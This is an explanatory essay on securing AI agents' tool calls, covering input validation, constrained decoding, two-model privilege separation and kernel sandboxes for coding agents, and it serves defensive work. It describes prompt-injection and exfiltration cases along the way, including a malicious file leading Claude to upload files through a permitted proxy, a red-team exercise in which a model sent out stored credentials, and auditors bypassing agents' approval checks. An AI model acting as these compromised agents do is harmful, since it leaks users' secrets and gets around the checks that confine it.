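Web developers had this problem with form fields long before agent developers had it with tool calls, and the flaws recorded in web applications give some idea of how much simple checks can do. In *An Empirical Analysis of Input Validation Mechanisms in Web Applications and Languages*, Scholte, Balzarotti and colleagues (2012) collected 7,691 reports of two kinds of flaw from a US government database. About half concerned SQL injection, and the rest concerned cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into a web page and the visitor's browser runs it.

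The researchers then examined 28 open-source PHP applications with especially many reported flaws. They traced 809 reports to the source code and worked out what kind of value each vulnerable field should have held. In 68% of the fields open to SQL injection and 35% of those open to cross-site scripting, it was a number, a yes-or-no value, a choice from a fixed set or a list of these. Simple type checks, such as checking that a record number is a number, would have closed most of the SQL flaws. Fields that had to accept arbitrary text accounted for only 7% of the SQL flaws and about a fifth of the scripting flaws.

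At this stage, the researchers only classified old flaws and didn't try the checks. They also chose applications with poor records, which probably contained more easy mistakes than most.

The same researchers did try the checks in *Preventing Input Validation Vulnerabilities in Web Applications through Automated Type Analysis*. They built a tool that infers a type for each field, such as integer, web address or single word, from normal use of a web application, then rejects any value that doesn't fit. They tested it on old versions of five applications, including WordPress and Moodle, by trying to exploit 229 known flaws using published lists of evasion tricks.

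| Kind of flaw | Known flaws | Stopped | In free-text fields | Type unknown | Field not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 120 | 100 (83%) | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Cross-site scripting | 109 | 71 (65%) | 22 | 2 | 14 |

The last three columns account for every flaw the tool missed. It stopped the attack wherever it had assigned a type narrower than free text. Most of the SQL flaws it missed were in fields it had never found. Agents' tools should avoid this problem, because their developers have already listed every field in the schema. Free-text fields are a harder problem, and agents' tools probably have more of them than web forms do.

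The 83% shouldn't be compared with the 76% of dangerous commands that the shell filter CARE caught, because Scholte and colleagues counted flaws and CARE's figure counts individual commands. A field that accepts only integers blocks SQL injection on every attempt, whereas a command that CARE misses will get through again whenever it is repeated.

Comparisons between programming languages provide weaker evidence. Java converts a field to a number before using it as one, and an attack string fails the conversion. Java accounted for 10% of the applications in the 2012 study but only 0.5% of the SQL injection reports. PHP, whose typing is looser, accounted for 52% of the applications and almost 80% of the reports. The researchers point out that Java programmers may simply be more careful.

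### What strict checking costs

A strict check can refuse legitimate requests. The type-learning tool at first labelled six vulnerable integer fields as yes-or-no fields because it had seen only the values 0 and 1 in them. With that rule, the application would have refused a request for record number 2. More examples fixed the problem, and the researchers describe the tool's false positive rate as low, but they don't say how many legitimate requests it refused. The security benefit of grammars is therefore better documented than their effect on convenience.

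When a web form rejects a person's input, they see an error message and try again. An agent can often correct its input too, if the message explains the rule. But if the rule rejects `ü` by mistake, the agent may search for `Muller` instead of `Müller` and wrongly tell the user that no such customer exists, with no sign that a check caused the error.

Somebody also has to write the grammars. One for dates or record numbers takes a minute, but web and email addresses are notoriously complicated, and a home-made rule for them is likely to be wrong. Ready-made checks help where they exist, but only 37 of the 78 web frameworks that Scholte and colleagues examined in the 2012 study offered any for complex kinds of text.

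Grammars need maintenance as well. Sassaman and colleagues describe Dejector, a tool from 2005 that starts with a set of approved queries and removes from PostgreSQL's grammar every rule that those queries don't use. It then accepts only queries with the same structures as the approved ones. Dejector uses PostgreSQL's own grammar so that it parses each query as the database would. This ties it to one version of the database's parser, so upgrading the database means updating Dejector too.

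Dejector suits an application that sends the same few kinds of query. It is much less useful for an analyst's agent, which is meant to write new queries. In the Doris server's `query` field, the model writes the entire statement, so the developer has to permit the node at the top of the parse tree, which covers all of it. Any valid statement then passes Su and Wassermann's test, including one that deletes a table. A general shell tool has the same weakness, because a destructive command can be valid shell syntax.

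A narrower tool sometimes avoids the problem. An agent that answers questions about deliveries can use a tool that takes one order number, which a grammar can describe completely. A coding agent can't rely only on such tools, because its job is to write and run programs that nobody has specified in advance.

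## The case for constraining what the model can write

When an application refuses a malformed argument, the agent has to write it again and may get it wrong again. Constrained decoding prevents malformed arguments, because the software that runs the model blocks every token that would break a grammar. Companies that sell access to models advertise this mainly for reliability, since one missing bracket in a tool call can stop a program. It also matters for security, because a narrow enough grammar limits what an attacker can make the model write.

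### From a schema to a choice of tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds some work to each step:

1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states joined by permitted moves. Each state stands for a point that valid output can reach, such as the middle of a field's value.
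2. During generation, the software keeps track of the current state.
3. It looks up which tokens that state permits and sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again.
5. It picks a token and moves to the next state.

If *p(t)* is the model's own probability for a token *t*, the new probability is:

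```
p'(t) = p(t) / Z    if the current state permits t
p'(t) = 0           otherwise

Z = the sum of p(s) over every permitted token s
```

Engines usually apply the constraint to the model's raw scores, before these become probabilities. In the notation of *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), the engine adds zero to the score of each permitted token and minus infinity to the rest, which gives the rest a probability of zero.

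The support-ticket tool from the previous section has a field with two permitted values, `newest` and `oldest`. Suppose the model has just written `{"order": "` and its vocabulary splits each word in two. The relevant part of the automaton is small:

```
start ──new──> A ──est──> end of value
start ──old──> B ──est──> end of value
```

The model might prefer to sort by price, which the tool can't do:

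| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| `new` | 0.48 | yes | 0.80 |
| `old` | 0.12 | yes | 0.20 |
| `price` | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| all others | 0.10 | no | 0 |

The permitted probabilities add up to 0.60, so the software divides each by 0.60. If it picks `new`, state A permits only `est`, whose probability then becomes 1, whatever probability the model gave it.

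The third step is hard to do quickly. Token boundaries don't always match the grammar's, and a single token may contain the end of a word, a quotation mark and a closing brace. *GRID* (2026), a paper on generating SQL, points out that a naive engine would reparse all the text so far for every candidate token at every step. Willard and Louf avoided this in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) by indexing in advance which tokens each state permits. The index for a slightly extended Python grammar took only about 50 MB. For structures that nest to any depth, an engine also needs a stack to track which brackets are open.

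### What current services enforce

Developers who rent a model can usually switch constrained decoding on with one setting. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a `strict: true` option that limits the model to arguments that fit the tool's schema, and OpenAI has a setting of the same name. But neither company supports all of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs* list different gaps:

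| Constraint | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each field | yes | yes |
| Choice from a fixed set | yes | yes, except for capitalisation |
| Regular expression for a string | yes | simple ones |
| Smallest and largest number | yes | no |
| Number of items in a list | yes | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Structures that contain themselves | yes | no |

OpenAI's support is narrower for models that a customer has fine-tuned, where it doesn't enforce regular expressions, number limits or list sizes.

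These gaps can mislead a developer. The Doris server's `max_rows` field ought to have an upper limit, and JSON Schema has a keyword for one, but Anthropic's service rejects any schema that uses it. Most of Anthropic's client libraries avoid the error by moving the limit into the field's description, which the model may not follow. Not all of these libraries then check the response against the original limit, and without that check the model can ask for any number of rows. Databricks' *Structured outputs* also lists limits on length and size that the company's service doesn't enforce.

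Developers who run their own models can choose among open-source engines. According to *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), the serving program vLLM includes both Outlines, which uses Willard and Louf's method, and a faster library called XGrammar. *XGrammar-2* (2026) presents a successor designed for agents' tool calls. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 schemas from real use and tested six engines, including OpenAI's and Google's, on speed, output quality and the kinds of constraint they cover. Results varied with the engine and the complexity of the schema, so a schema that works with one engine may not work with another.

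Compiling a new schema also takes time, up to about 90 seconds according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS then stores the compiled grammar for 24 hours, which suits a tool whose schema rarely changes.

### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees only that the finished output follows the grammar, so the model can still generate any string the grammar allows.

The file-search tool's schema declares `pattern` and `directory` as strings. The value `R&D` fits that schema but is unsafe to paste into a shell command. A plain string field can hold anything that a shell or database might misread, and strict mode ensures only that the JSON around the value is well formed.

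A field that accepts only a few values can still hold the wrong one. Suppose a field that sets the order of support tickets accepts only `new` or `old`, and a hidden instruction in one ticket leaves `new` with a probability of 0.01 and `old` with 0.04, while the rest goes to forbidden tokens. After the forbidden tokens are removed and the probabilities renormalised, `old` has a probability of 0.80. The attacker can't get a forbidden word into the field but has probably reversed the order of the tickets.

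Even the guarantee about form has exceptions. With both OpenAI and Anthropic, the output may not fit the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit partway through. Anthropic also warns that a value from a fixed set may come back with different capitalization and no error. If the model returned `Newest`, the lookup table in the ticket tool would harmlessly raise an error, but a program that replaces unfamiliar values with a default might do the wrong thing without reporting an error.

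### Why the receiving program should check again

The constraint applies only while the model generates the text. Before that text reaches an interpreter, other programs may fill in missing fields, shorten strings or join values, and two JSON parsers can interpret the same text differently. Any of these can reintroduce what the grammar ruled out.

A tool may also receive calls from unconstrained models. An MCP server accepts calls from any client that can connect to it, and nothing in a call shows whether the model's output was constrained. The Doris server would therefore have needed its own check on `db_name` even if its developers had published a strict schema.

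A schema can also stop matching the program it describes. If an administrator removes a database from the server but not from the schema, the model can still choose it. OpenAI suggests generating the schema from the program's type definitions, or adding an automatic test that flags a change to either one. The same definition can then serve for both checks, so the second check takes very little extra work. In the file-search tool, `parse_pattern` should still run before `grep`.

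### Whether a fixed format makes answers worse

If a tool call doesn't parse, the agent can't use it, even when the answer in it is correct. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* makes this case for constraints, arguing that a reliable format often matters more in agents than the quality of the prose.

However, *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (September 2026) finds that output can have the right form but the wrong content, a "semantic gap" that varies with model size. It also cites work from this year on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which constrained decoding made the output valid but lowered accuracy on mathematics problems and slowed the models down.

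One cause is that the engine checks tokens one at a time and can't tell where a permitted token will lead. Suppose the file-search tool offers a menu with two folders, `sales-archive` and `invoices`, and the model wants a third, `sales-reports`, which isn't on it. The model's probabilities for the whole names are:

```
sales-reports   0.60   (not on the menu)
invoices        0.35
sales-archive   0.05
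```

The first token is either `sales`, with a probability of 0.65, or `invoices`, with 0.35. The menu permits both, but the only permitted continuation after `sales` is `-archive`. The model therefore chooses `sales-archive` 65% of the time, although it gave that name the lowest probability of the three. If the engine could compare whole names and discard only the forbidden one, the model would choose `sales-archive` 12.5% of the time (0.05 / 0.40).

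Telling the model the permitted names beforehand should help, because it will then mostly favor them. Anthropic automatically adds a prompt that explains the expected format. Better engines for enforcing the grammar avoid some other problems. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains that a grammar can force the model to break words into tokens in unusual places, which makes it behave oddly, and that a poor engine may block valid output. Researchers call an engine "minimally invasive" if it lets the model write every valid output it could have written without the constraint.

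No engine can produce the right answer if the grammar doesn't allow it. OpenAI warns that when the input has nothing to do with the schema, a model may invent values to fill it, so a list of allowed values should usually include an option such as "none of these".

The evidence of lost accuracy comes mostly from small models and may not apply to the largest commercial ones. But even a small semantic gap matters for safety, because a well-formed call that names the wrong folder runs without the noticeable error that a malformed call usually causes.

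### How much an attacker can send through a field

If the model can't write arbitrary text, neither can an attacker who has taken control of it. Information theory gives a way to measure the difference. A field with *k* possible values can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, while a free string of *n* bytes can carry up to 8*n*, because each byte has 256 possible values:

| Field | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
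| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of 1,000 fixed values | about 10 bits |
| The search-pattern grammar, up to 64 characters | about 387 bits |
| A free string of 64 bytes | 512 bits |
| A free string of 1,000 bytes | 8,000 bits |

The search-pattern grammar stops `grep` from reading a value as an option, but it leaves about three quarters of the capacity of a free string of the same length. For example, it accepts the sentence "Please delete the reports folder". The sentence is harmless as a `grep` search phrase, but another model that reads it may take it as an instruction. A grammar that protects `grep` can therefore do very little to protect a model that reads the value later.

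*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) turns this measure into a rule in a system called FIDES, which labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records its type. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no values at the bottom and strings at the top. When an isolated model reads an untrusted page and answers yes or no, a developer may allow that answer to influence an important action, because the page has contributed only one bit. A string from the same page can't be used this way.

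One bit is enough to approve a payment, though, and an agent that asks a hundred yes-or-no questions about a page takes in up to a hundred bits. The measure limits how many different things an attacker can bring about, but not necessarily the harm. *APPA* (2026), which describes another system for tracking data in agents, therefore treats trust in a permitted value as a separate decision that a developer must make explicitly.

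### Two models with a narrow channel between them

The best-known security design of this kind splits the agent into two models. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a privileged model, which takes requests from the user and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

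Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs an instruction to fetch the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to summarize `$VAR1`, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model's last instruction is to show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so hidden instructions in the email never reach it.

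Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only has to sort text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can confirm that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on. Constrained decoding suits this case well because it can restrict the model's output to the allowed categories.

If the privileged model sends a message to an address stored as `$VAR1`, its output fits any schema that permits such a name, but the controller later replaces the name with the address the quarantined model found. An attacker may have supplied that address, so the receiving program has to check it after the replacement. Willison called his original pattern "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text through. He later welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that addresses a flaw in the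 pattern by also checking where each piece of data may go.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, placed Willison's idea among six patterns. All of them follow one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Besides the two-model pattern, they are:

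- **Action selector:** the model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan, then execute:** the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a tightly constrained answer, which the agent then combines with the others.
- **Code, then execute:** the model writes a whole program in advance, and that program handles the untrusted data.
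- **Context minimisation:** the application removes text the model no longer needs, such as the user's original request.

One of their case studies is an assistant that finds and sorts a user's files. With a fixed list of actions, the assistant is immune to hidden instructions but loses most of its ability to search by meaning. If it commits in advance to the commands for finding and moving files, an attacker can still get it to find private files and move them to a public drive. The researchers prefer map-reduce for this task. One model reads each file and can only answer yes or no or name a category, so the worst a malicious file can do is end up in the wrong place.

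This works less well when the agent needs to understand what it reads. For a coding agent, the strictest design in the paper lets a quarantined model turn outside documentation into a list of functions with names of at most 30 characters, so the agent loses every explanation and example. The researchers call a successful injection "unlikely" in this design, but they are more confident about yes-or-no answers. Their caution is reasonable because a 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores can carry nearly 180 bits.

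### Replacing text with numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of such restrictions in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In their design, the quarantined model can send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed set, or short lists of these. They built three agents with and without the defence.

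The shopping agent has to buy a product that matches a request. The quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median scores and the number of reviews. The attack was a review with hidden instructions not to buy the product.

The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots. In the attack, the attacker tried to extract private details from the user's calendar.

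The third agent fixes software bugs. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category, an estimate of the fix's size and a list of suspicious places in the code, by file and line number. Another model writes three possible plans from this list. A quarantined judge, which may read the original report, returns only the number of the best plan. The attack added a request to create an unrelated file.

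| Agent | Tasks completed without the defence | With it | Attacks that succeeded without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence caused no measurable loss of performance in shopping or scheduling, where scores and time slots hold nearly everything the agent needs. In bug fixing, it reduced the agent's successes by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in real bug reports, which numbers and categories can't convey. They also needed considerable testing to find a workable set of fields for that agent.

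The zeros follow from the design, since a number can't contain the injected request. The tests mainly confirm that the researchers implemented the design correctly. The tests don't cover an attacker who misleads the quarantined model into giving a good product a low score or pointing to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this but classify it as deception rather than prompt injection. Taking the median score limits the effect of one dishonest review, but the bug-fixing agent has no similar protection against a dishonest report.

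The defence also restricts only what passes between the models. Once the bug-fixing agent has its list and its plan, it can run any shell command and write any code. In the experiments, it did so inside an isolated Docker container.

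## The case for confining the program that runs

Filters, grammars and schemas rely on predicting what a command will do from its text. A sandbox limits what the command can do while it runs, so it doesn't depend on that prediction. Some security engineers therefore put sandboxing first and treat checks on text as a useful extra.

### Why some engineers rank the sandbox first

*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in October 2025, ranks sandboxing first among three ways of running an agent's commands (RCE stands for remote code execution). Dedicated tool handlers come second. These are functions, such as a file-search tool, that build one kind of command from a few arguments. Lists of "safe" shell commands that run without approval come last.

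For handlers, Trail of Bits recommends avoiding the shell and placing two hyphens before any value the model supplies:

```
subprocess.run(["grep", "-r", "--", pattern, directory])
```

`grep` doesn't treat anything after `--` as an option, so a user can now search weather records for `-40`. Lists of safe commands rank lower because programs such as `find` and `git` have many options, some of which write files or run other programs. The company's auditors had bypassed the approval checks of three popular agents. They based their ranking on experience from such audits, not a controlled comparison, so developers can't use it to judge how much safer each step up is.

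In *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, Willison (2026) reached a similar view after researchers reported a since-fixed flaw in the list of commands that Snowflake's data agent treated as safe. He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do, and to rely on "deterministic sandboxes" outside the agent. A deterministic rule gives the same result for the same command every time, whereas a model that judges commands may not. Because the rule is outside the agent, the agent can't lift it even if persuasive text leads it to try.

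Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* supports this argument with figures for its own models. On a prompt injection benchmark, about 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, but 5–6% did when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful request, and Claude sent out stored credentials in 24 of 25 trials. The request came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped the leak.

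### A refused write, step by step

Suppose the file-search tool still pastes its values into a shell string, so the search for R&D makes the shell try to run a program named `D`. This machine happens to have one, a script that archives a folder and keeps a log in the user's home directory. The application runs the shell in a sandbox that makes every file read-only except those in a temporary folder. The search then goes as follows:

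1. The sandbox sets its limits through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program the shell starts will inherit them.
2. The shell starts `grep`, which searches the current directory for the letter R. The sandbox permits reading, so this works.
3. The shell starts `D`, which reads `reports`.
4. `D` asks the kernel to open `/home/user/d.log` for writing. Such a request is a system call, and ordinary programs can't write to a file without one.
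5. The kernel finds that the file is in a read-only area and returns the error "Read-only file system".
6. The application passes the error to the model as text.

The kernel's confinement didn't depend on identifying the ampersand as dangerous or working out what `D` was for. Disguising the command might get it past a filter, but it wouldn't help an attacker here, because the program would still need access to the same file.

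A sandbox limits the damage from a badly built command but doesn't fix the command, so a user who searches for "R&D" still gets no results. The developer should pass the arguments as a list even when the program is sandboxed.

Claude Code users can check their sandbox in much the same way. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create an empty file in the home directory. A working sandbox should normally block this.

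### How sandboxes enforce their limits

On Linux, developers often combine two kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock lets a program declare which folders it and its descendants may read or write, and the kernel refuses access to the rest. Seccomp filters system calls, so it can block every attempt to open a network connection. Developers add Landlock because seccomp can't easily filter by which file a program is trying to open, as Haugland (2026) explains in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*. On a Mac, Seatbelt restricts both file and network access with one set of rules. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome and several coding agents still use it.

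Another Linux tool, bubblewrap, gives a program its own view of the file system. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses it to make the whole file system read-only and then make the project's folders writable again.

Containers such as Docker's give a program its own files, process list and network. But the program still sends its system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let it escape the container. A user-space kernel such as gVisor reduces this risk by handling most system calls in an ordinary program and passing only a few to the host's kernel.

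A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the machine. This isolation is stronger, but a full virtual machine takes time to start and needs its own share of memory. Small virtual machines, such as Firecracker's, omit most of the simulated hardware and start much faster.

Programs compiled to WebAssembly can't make system calls directly. They can call only the functions that the surrounding application gives them, so a program can't write a file unless the application provides a function for it. Willison packaged a small version of Python this way and reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out. That result is encouraging, but the test was informal. Most existing command-line programs won't run in WebAssembly until somebody rebuilds them, so it suits short calculations better than general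 shell work.

### Network access and passwords

A sandbox must limit both file and network access to prevent leaks. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private keys, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

A common design removes the program's direct route to the network and leaves only a connection to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each hostname against a list. In Claude Code, the list starts empty, and by default the agent asks the user about each new host.

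The proxy can also keep passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox. In Deno Sandbox, a hosted product that Willison describes, a program receives a placeholder instead of a secret key. When the program sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it elsewhere.

Claude Code on the web does something similar for Git. Its proxy checks that the agent is pushing to the configured branch, then attaches the real token. The proxy reads the content of the request to make this check, so even a design built around isolation includes some validation.

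### How current coding agents confine commands

The developers of coding agents have chosen different boundaries:

| Product | Mechanism | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seatbelt on Macs, bubblewrap on Linux | writes to the project and a temporary folder; asks about new hosts |
| Codex | Seatbelt on Macs, bubblewrap or Landlock on Linux | writes to the project; no network |
| Cursor | Seatbelt on Macs, Landlock and seccomp on Linux | asks before going online |
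| Claude Cowork | a full virtual machine | sees only folders the user has shared |
| claude.ai | a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | temporary files; no access to the user's computer |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the limits on Codex. The sandboxing mechanism on Linux seems to have changed recently. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex used Landlock and seccomp, while Vaughan's account from May 2026 lists bubblewrap as the main method and Landlock as the fallback. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, with expected network destinations allowed and unfamiliar ones subject to approval.

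The developers of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, chose sandboxing as an alternative to very detailed lists of permitted commands, according to their *Agent Sandboxing*. On Macs, they rejected containers because containers would run only Linux programs, and they rejected virtual machines because those started too slowly and used too much memory.

Anthropic accepted those drawbacks for Cowork, its agent for general office work. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can judge a shell command when the agent asks about it. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement.

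Anthropic found that even programmers using Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. When Anthropic used sandboxing internally, requests fell by 84% because commands could run without approval within the sandbox's limits. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox.

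The two percentages are good evidence that isolation makes agents more convenient. They also support the security case indirectly, since a user who gets fewer questions may read each one more carefully. But they don't measure how many harmful actions either sandbox prevented, and because each company measured interruptions in its own product, they don't show whose sandbox is better.

Sandboxes also cause failures that agents have to understand. Cursor's agents at first kept repeating a blocked command without asking for wider permissions. Cursor's developers changed the error messages to show which restriction had blocked the command and sometimes to suggest asking for permission. The agents then performed significantly better on the company's internal tests.

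### What a sandbox has to let through

A coding agent's sandbox has to let it change the project's files. The kernel will therefore allow an edit that deletes half the code as well as a correct one, because both are writes to the same folder. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage anything in a folder the user shares with Cowork. Users can reduce the damage by making a folder read-only or by allowing changes but not deletions, if the task permits.

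Some permitted writes can have effects outside the sandbox later. A Git hook, for example, is a script that Git runs automatically after certain events. If a sandboxed command could change a hook, the user might later run it with full access. Claude Code and Cursor therefore protect hooks and certain settings files even inside the project. Protecting these files on Linux is harder with Landlock alone, because Landlock can't block a file inside a folder it permits, as Nav, Norway's labour and welfare administration, points out in *Your sandbox confines the process, not the token* (2026). Nav uses bubblewrap to protect them where it is available.

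A sandbox also needs to limit what commands can read. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets them read almost every file on the computer, including files that hold passwords. Unless the user blocks access to those files, the sandbox relies on its network limits to stop commands from sending the contents out.

Permitted network addresses create a similar problem. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so its proxy allowed connections to them. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could lead Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address.

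Anthropic fixed the flaw by having the proxy accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. The company now treats permitting a domain as granting access to every function available there. It also noted that its standard isolation software had been reliable, while the proxy it built itself had failed.

### When the sandbox is missing or incomplete

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user enables it. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, although a setting can prevent it from starting instead. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports the stricter setting, since a user may not notice that the commands are unconfined.

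The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If a developer had run the Apache Doris server locally, Claude Code's shell sandbox would not have contained its flaw. To cover everything, the user has to put all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary.

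Some programs don't work inside the sandbox. Docker is incompatible with it, and most database clients can't connect through its proxy, so users can list commands to run outside it. Claude Code checks commands against this list by matching their text, which is the kind of check the sandbox was meant to make less important. The matching is conservative, since every command in a chain has to match and a command that redirects output to a file stays in the sandbox. OpenAI's Codex also lets users write rules for exceptions based on how a command begins.

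An agent may also be able to request an exception. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can propose running it again outside the sandbox, and the user or a classifier decides, depending on the settings. An administrator can turn this option off, but then the agent can't complete some tasks.

Cowork's first design had no such exceptions, because the agent itself ran inside the virtual machine. But any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent outside so that it could still respond and help with errors. The agent still runs code inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. Willison recommends the same arrangement and has helped release three sandbox servers that several coding agents can use.

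Isolation can also hide problems from the people responsible for security. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their monitoring software couldn't see inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but admits that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached other organisations' real systems.

### The query that a sandbox can't stop

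People who favour validation can point to a command that does all its damage outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent manages support tickets through a database client. The client runs in a sandbox that permits one network connection, to the database. The model is supposed to look up a ticket but writes:

```
DELETE FROM tickets
```

The client sends the query to the database server, which deletes every ticket because the client's account has permission to do so. Confining the client does not prevent this, because the client opens no forbidden file and contacts no forbidden address. A check on the query could have refused the deletion, and a tool that accepts only a ticket number could have prevented it.

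Nav makes the same argument about GitHub, where many programmers store and review code. A perfectly confined agent can still merge its own unreviewed changes if it holds a token that allows this. Nav therefore wraps the GitHub and Git commands to block merges, deletions and about sixty other operations. It calls the wrapper a "best-effort command filter" and relies on GitHub's own rules to stop an agent that gets around it. Nav hasn't caught an agent deleting a repository, so its controls are a precaution.

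Supporters of isolation can answer that the limit belongs on the database account. With a read-only account, the server rejects a deletion however the model words it. Anthropic says an agent with read-only database access is suitable for far wider use than one that can change live data.

Read-only access works for an agent that only answers questions. If its job includes deleting duplicate tickets, its account needs permission to delete, and that permission also allows it to delete a ticket that a customer is still waiting on.

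## Does the checker read the text as the interpreter will?

A sandbox around a database client can't stop a harmful query, so the developer may add a check that reads the query's text before the database does. The check and the database usually read the text with different programs. If the two programs interpret the same text differently, a mismatch called a parser differential, the database runs a different query from the one the check approved.

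The problem affects blocklists and allowlists alike. Write *x* for the text, *C(x)* for what the checker makes of it and *E(x)* for what the interpreter makes of it:

```
the checker tests       C(x)
the interpreter runs    E(x)
```

A test of *C(x)* protects the interpreter only if *C(x)* and *E(x)* match for all text that the checker accepts. Refused text never runs, so they don't need to match there. This favours narrow grammars. With the search-pattern grammar, the checker and `grep` have to agree only on the short strings it allows. A blocklist for shell commands accepts almost everything, so its parser has to read almost any command as the shell would.

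### How a shell gets from text to a command

Bash changes a line of text several times before it runs anything. GNU's *Shell Operation*, part of the Bash manual, gives the order:

1. Bash reads the text.
2. It splits the text into words and operators, such as `&` and `|`, and takes quotation marks into account. It also replaces aliases, which are abbreviations that the user has defined.
3. It groups the words and operators into commands.
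4. It performs expansions, which replace parts of words with other text.
5. It sets up redirections, such as sending output to a file, and removes them from the arguments.
6. It runs the command and may wait for it to finish.

GNU's *Shell Expansions* gives the order in which Bash performs expansions. Bash first expands braces, a shorthand for several similar words. It then fills in home directories, variables, arithmetic results and the output of nested commands. Next it splits the results into words again, then replaces wildcards with the names of matching files. It removes quotation marks last.

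Suppose the variable `YEAR` holds `2025` and a user runs this search:

```
grep "R&D" $YEAR/*.txt
```

The words change as follows:

| Stage | Words |
|---|---|
| After the first split | `grep`, `"R&D"`, `$YEAR/*.txt` |
| After filling in variables | `grep`, `"R&D"`, `2025/*.txt` |
| After replacing wildcards | `grep`, `"R&D"`, `2025/april.txt`, `2025/may.txt` |
| After removing quotation marks | `grep`, `R&D`, `2025/april.txt`, `2025/may.txt` |

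A filter that refuses any raw text containing an ampersand would block this harmless search, even though Bash treats the quoted ampersand as an ordinary character. A shell deletes the quotation marks only after they have "done their job", as GNU's *The Stages of Word Expansion* puts it.

Controlling which files the command opens is harder, because neither file name appears in the text. The names depend on the variable's value and on what the folder contains when the command runs. If `YEAR` held `2025 drafts`, the later split would turn one word into two, and `grep` would search a file named `2025` and the text files in `drafts`. Even a perfect parser couldn't predict the file names without the same variables and files as the shell.

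Filters such as Continue's evaluator and CARE parse a command before judging it, which avoids some of these mistakes, but their parsers are separate from the shell's and can still interpret the command differently. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), errors in how Claude Code parsed shell commands let some commands past its read-only check, and Anthropic replaced its blocklist with an allowlist. The security company Adversa AI judged in June 2026 that ten of eleven open-source agents were exploitable at the shell boundary, though some of them had no filter.

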